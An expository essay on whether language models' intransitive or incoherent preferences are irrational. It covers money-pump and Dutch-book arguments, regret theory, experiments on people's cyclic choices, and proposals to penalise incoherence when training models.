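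Intransitive choices alone do not make a model irrational. They may come from noise or the order of the options rather than from preferences. Even if they reflect preferences, concluding that rationality forbids them requires a further premise. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that AI research has no unified definition of rationality. Expected utility theory defines an agent as rational if its preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, which include transitivity. Calling intransitive preferences irrational in this sense only restates that they are intransitive. Showing that they are also a defect requires an argument such as the money pump.

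### What a user's statements imply

Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C. We can infer that the user prefers A to C only if we assume their preferences are transitive. Without that assumption, they might instead prefer C to A, be indifferent between them, or have no view.

A model could therefore reasonably answer, "If your preferences are transitive, you prefer A to C." A test should either accept this conditional answer or state in the prompt that the user's preferences are transitive. The answer "You have no preference" is wrong with or without transitivity, because nothing the user said supports it and transitivity would make it false.

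A valid deduction from the transitivity axiom can be a bad prediction about a person whose preferences aren't transitive. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, asked 100 students to choose between gambles designed to produce cycles. With one set of gambles, 63 students chose Z over Y and Y over X the first time they were asked, and 59 of those 63 then chose X over Z. A model that inferred the last choice from the first two would have been wrong about nearly all of them, though this is an extreme case.

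Models may be prone to this kind of error. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), five models predicted how people would choose between gambles in up to 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payout, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

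A person who always takes the higher average payout chooses transitively, so a model that predicts people will choose this way also predicts transitive choices. But Liu and colleagues didn't test transitivity. Their standard of maximizing average payout is also stricter than expected utility theory, which allows risk aversion.

People make a similar assumption about one another. In a second task, the models saw which set of objects a person had chosen and had to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. Assuming that a user is consistent is therefore a normal way to interpret what they say. In 2023, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake and attributed intransitive preferences to a user who had expressed none.

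### The money pump

The best-known argument against intransitive preferences is that they allow a trader to take an agent's money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A:

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $2 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $3 |

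After three trades, the agent has A again and is $3 poorer. The trader can then start over.

The price has to be low enough for the agent to accept. The online essay *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that an agent's preference might be too weak for it to make even the smallest payment that exists. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) assumes this can't happen, because anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin.

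ChatGPT's answers followed the pattern A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C. An agent with these preferences might swap A for C at no charge, since it considers them equally good. It would then pay $1 to move from C to B and another $1 to move from B to A, for a loss of $2. An agent that keeps what it has when indifferent would not make the first swap, so it would lose nothing.

The trader could try to break the tie by adding one cent to C. If the agent accepts, it ends up $1.99 poorer. But an agent can remain indifferent between two options when one improves slightly, like the person torn between Paris and Rome. Gustafsson acknowledges that assuming the extra cent must make the agent prefer C already presupposes a limited form of transitivity.

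He therefore gives another argument, which turns the tie into a full cycle. It uses three gambles, each of which pays A, B or C depending on which of three events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in the first two events, because A ≻ B and B ≻ C, and equally good in the third, because A ~ C. The agent should therefore prefer gamble 1. It should also prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, because in each case the first gamble is better in two events and equally good in the other. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the trader can charge the agent for every swap.

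This argument replaces the assumption about the cent with a dominance principle, under which an agent prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better. Someone who accepts the principle can't treat ChatGPT's pattern as a harmless exception just because it contains no cycle.

### Foresight and refusing to trade

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the standard pump. It can predict that it would accept the last trade, from B to A, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $3 less. It would rather have C and be down only $1, so it makes the first trade and refuses the second. It has not been exploited, because it paid $1 for something it prefers to A.

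Gustafsson's reply is to change the order of the offers. The agent holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

If the agent reached the last offer, it would accept, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So at the first offer it is choosing between B and A minus $1, and it pays if it prefers A to B by more than $1. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but in this version it pays because it foresees that its preferences would lead it to accept a later one.

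Dougherty gives a similar reply in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, modifying the pump and using dominance reasoning to answer the objection that the agent would foresee the exploitation. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* gives another, describing a different series of choices in which foresight leads to a self-defeating result. Its argument doesn't require the agent to keep trusting that it will choose rationally later, after it has already chosen irrationally.

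Another defence is to decide at the start to refuse every trade and then stick to the plan. Gustafsson argues that this doesn't rescue the preferences. When the last offer comes, the agent still prefers C to A, so keeping A means choosing against its own preference. If it changes its preferences to match the plan, it has given up the cycle, which is what Gustafsson thinks it should do. It might refuse because it dislikes being exploited, but he considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake, since the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. This last reply is the weakest, because people often think that having made a plan is itself a reason to follow it.

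The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not settle the dispute because, as the online essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out, it makes no reference to exploitation. The money pump argument needs separate premises, including that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, and that preferences which would force an agent to do this in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if the agent never meets a trader who could exploit them.

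According to Gustafsson, a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows about it in advance, because losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily irrational. A model that receives each offer in a separate conversation has no record of the other offers. If a trader takes money from it this way, the model doesn't meet Gustafsson's condition for irrationality, although the money's owner still loses it.

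Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* also gives an argument that doesn't involve trading: cyclic preferences are themselves defective because, whatever the agent chooses, it prefers some alternative. This argument avoids the complications of foresight and planning, but it only works against full cycles. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C, the agent can choose A without preferring either alternative.

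### Reasons to allow cycles

Some theorists deny that rationality requires transitivity. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn defended intransitive preferences in a 1991 article, and the economist Paul Anand did so in 1993. The disagreement is largely about whether an option has a value independent of the alternatives. If each lottery has its own score, the lotteries can always be ranked by score. Fishburn developed a theory in which a function φ(L, M) scores each pair of lotteries instead, with L ≻ M when φ(L, M) is positive. The resulting preferences may not fit into a single order.

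The Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, which the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula described in 1959, shows how comparing pairs can produce a cycle. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2, $4, $9 | $5 |
| B | $1, $6, $8 | $5 |
| C | $3, $5, $7 | $5 |

If the draws are independent, any two lotteries have nine equally likely combinations of prizes:

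- A pays more than B in five of the nine: $2 and $4 each beat $1, and $9 beats all three of B's prizes.
- B pays more than C in five: $6 beats $3 and $5, and $8 beats all three.
- C pays more than A in five: $3 beats $2, while $5 and $7 each beat $2 and $4.

Each lottery therefore beats the next with probability 5/9, so an agent that always picks the more likely winner will choose in a cycle. With three lotteries, the smallest of the three winning probabilities can be as high as about 61.8%.

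This rule makes sense for some goals. Butler and Pogrebna give the example of a reward for picking the best-performing portfolio. Suppose an investor gets a bonus if the lottery she picks pays more than the other one on offer. Between A and C, she should pick C, which gives her a 5/9 chance of the bonus. If she picked A because A beats B and B beats C, she would have only a 4/9 chance.

But the investor's choices don't violate expected utility theory once her options are described in terms of the bonus. Picking A gives her a 5/9 chance of the bonus when the alternative is B and a 4/9 chance when the alternative is C. A is therefore a different lottery in each pair, and in every pair she picks the option with the better chance. The cycle appears only because the description lists the dollar prizes but not the bonus. A test of a language model could produce the same kind of cycle if the prompt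 led the model to choose based on something other than the listed prizes.

An agent that cared only about the money could not justify following the same rule that way. If it followed it and paid ten cents per swap, it would move from A to C to B and back to A, losing 30 cents and facing the same prizes as before.

If options could be redescribed without limit, no set of choices could count as intransitive. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home feels cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home to avoid mountaineering can reasonably count as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. His rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This is sensible, but it makes applying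 the transitivity axiom depend on a prior judgement about what is worth caring about.

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, gives another reason for pairwise comparison. It assumes that people consider how they will feel if the option they rejected turns out better. In this example, the colour of a ball determines the prize in all three bets, and each colour is equally likely:

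| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet P | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Bet Q | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Bet R | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Suppose regret grows with the square of the amount missed. Someone who takes Q instead of P misses $20 if the ball is blue, which counts as 400. Someone who takes P instead of Q misses $10 if the ball is red and $10 if it is white, which counts as 100 + 100 = 200. Taking P therefore causes less regret. By the same calculation, Q causes less regret than R, and R less than P, so the preferences form a cycle.

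All three bets offer equal chances of $10, $20 and $30. Under expected utility theory they are the same lottery, so an agent should be indifferent between them. An agent that chose whichever bet was more likely to pay more would also cycle, but in the opposite direction, since Q pays more than P for two of the three colours. The direction of a cycle can therefore help to identify its cause.

### Cycles in people's choices

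Butler and Pogrebna used the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox to design their gambles, but didn't tell participants to choose the gamble more likely to win. The participants, 100 University of Warwick students, chose twice between the gambles in every pair from 11 sets of three. Each student then played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Excluding one control set, 26.5% of the sets of choices formed cycles. That figure alone proves little, because choosing by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time. But the rate was 59% for the set of gambles mentioned earlier, which has the same prizes, in pounds, as gambles X, Y and Z in Birnbaum's experiment.

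The repeated questions give better evidence. Students made the same three choices both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, while coin tosses would produce about 125. Of the 366, 117 (32%) were cycles. If cycles were only mistakes, they should have been less common among the answers students repeated than among all answers. Butler and Pogrebna conclude that most of the cycles reflected real preferences.

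Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, accepts part of this conclusion. Using his true-and-error model, he found convincing evidence of one particular cycle in three of the 11 sets, where he estimated that 34% to 51% of the students had cyclic preferences. His estimate for this cycle averaged 18% across all 11 sets.

However, this cycle ran in the opposite direction from the one that picking the more likely winner would cause. In those three sets, no student made the predicted cycle both times. Birnbaum therefore rejects the rule as a description of how people choose and considers the results more consistent with regret.

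The set with the most cycles also fits his method poorly. Between the two rounds, the students had to rank the three gambles in each set. In the second round, 33 of the students who had shown the main cycle in that set no longer did, and 13 others had adopted it. Ranking the gambles may have made some students reconsider, but the design can't separate this effect from the effect of answering again.

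These results weaken the assumption that people's preferences are always transitive, but they don't weaken the case for transitivity as a standard, because people can have a stable preference and still be unwise to act on it. The gambles would also be a more demanding test for language models than Tversky's gambles, which revealed little intransitivity in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment.

### Transitive choices that violate expected utility theory

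Passing a transitivity test doesn't show that a model maximises expected utility. An agent that ranks lotteries by their worst possible outcome doesn't maximise expected utility, but its choices are always transitive because the worst outcomes can be put in order. In Butler and Pogrebna's set with the most cycles, the worst payouts are £3 for X, £10 for Y and £5 for Z, so the agent ranks Y first, Z second and X last.

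The same agent would rather have $1 for certain than a 99.9% chance of $100 and a 0.1% chance of nothing. It would still take the $1 if the chance of $100 were 99.9999%. No utility function fits these choices. If p is the chance of winning $100, the agent's preference for the sure $1 requires

u($1) > p × u($100) + (1 − p) × u($0)

for every p below 1. As p approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches u($100), so u($1) would have to be at least as large as u($100). But the agent prefers a sure $100 to a sure $1, which requires u($100) > u($1).

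An agent that ranks lotteries by their worst outcome violates continuity, because no mixture of $100 and nothing is exactly as good to it as $1. It also violates independence, because it prefers $100 to $1 but is indifferent between a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $1. Both of those lotteries have the same worst outcome, which is nothing.

A model that followed this rule could get a perfect score on every choice test of transitivity and still give poor financial advice. Adding more gambles to a choice test that measures only transitivity would not reveal the problem. The four-axiom test by Tak and colleagues could detect it because that test also covers continuity and independence.

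### Correcting incoherent models

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper discussed the practical risk in *Dutch books and money pumps*, a 2025 conference paper. According to Andrews, they observed that a trader can directly exploit language models with intransitive preferences through money pumps, and models with incoherent probabilities through Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee one side a loss. They also proposed fixing these problems by correcting a model's outputs after it produces them.

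A correction of this kind can stop a money pump, but it has to settle which preference was wrong. If a model reports A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, reversing any one of these produces a consistent ranking:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C |

Each repair puts a different option first, and consistency gives no reason to choose between them.

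Andrews's *Revealed Rationality*, revised in August 2026, proposes dealing with incoherence during training instead. He suggests generating artificial choice problems, recording the model's answers, and penalising the model according to how far its answers depart from any consistent objective. No human has to label the right answers. The paper reports no training experiments.

One of his penalties uses shopping decisions. Suppose a model has $8 to spend. When apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, it buys four apples. When the prices are reversed, it buys four pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $4. The first decision therefore implies that it prefers four apples to four pears, and the second implies the opposite. The penalty depends on how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. Here they would have to fall by half, so the penalty is 0.5.

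A choice counts as evidence that the model prefers the chosen basket to every other basket it could have afforded, and the test checks for contradictions along chains of such preferences. Chen and colleagues used this measure to test GPT-3.5, whose average penalty was below 0.003. But their tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. With two goods, any longer cycle also implies a direct contradiction between two of the choices, so such a test provides little evidence about transitivity over long chains.

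Andrews considers this approach more complete than testing selected properties. If a model's answers pass, some utility function fits all of them, so no other test of those answers could show a violation of the standard, though answers to new questions could. He also recommends asking the same question in several wordings, so that the penalty covers contradictions caused by the wording, and testing consistency within one assigned role at a time.

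The same idea applies to probabilities, which expected utility calculations also require. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall within various ranges. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a range just below zero, 0.3833 for a range just above it, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader could make a profit of 0.0334 whatever the stock did, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, by betting on both separate ranges and against the combined one.

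The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold, much as they lowered accuracy in the experiments on distraction. More coherent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, but a perfectly coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

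Coherent preferences can be just as misguided, as Andrews emphasises. Suppose a model's choices fit a utility function u and satisfy all four axioms. A second model that always ranked the same lotteries in the opposite order would satisfy them too, with the utility function −u:

EU(L) ≥ EU(M) if and only if −EU(L) ≤ −EU(M)

If the first model served its user perfectly, the second would do as much harm as possible, and both would get a penalty of zero. A model that always spent half its budget on each good would also get no penalty in the shopping test, even if its user disliked one of the goods.

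Andrews therefore recommends the penalties only alongside other training signals. He also notes that full expected utility theory may be too strict a standard, because it rules out the extra caution that some people might want an AI system to show when probabilities are unknown. Weaker axioms allow this caution, so developers who use such a penalty must first decide which behaviour it should discourage.

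Even when a model's preferences are fully consistent, which objective it pursues matters in practice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* makes this point about investing, where anyone who lets a model allocate their money also defers to its preferences. A cautious investor could lose more than they can afford if they rely on a model that consistently prefers risky portfolios.
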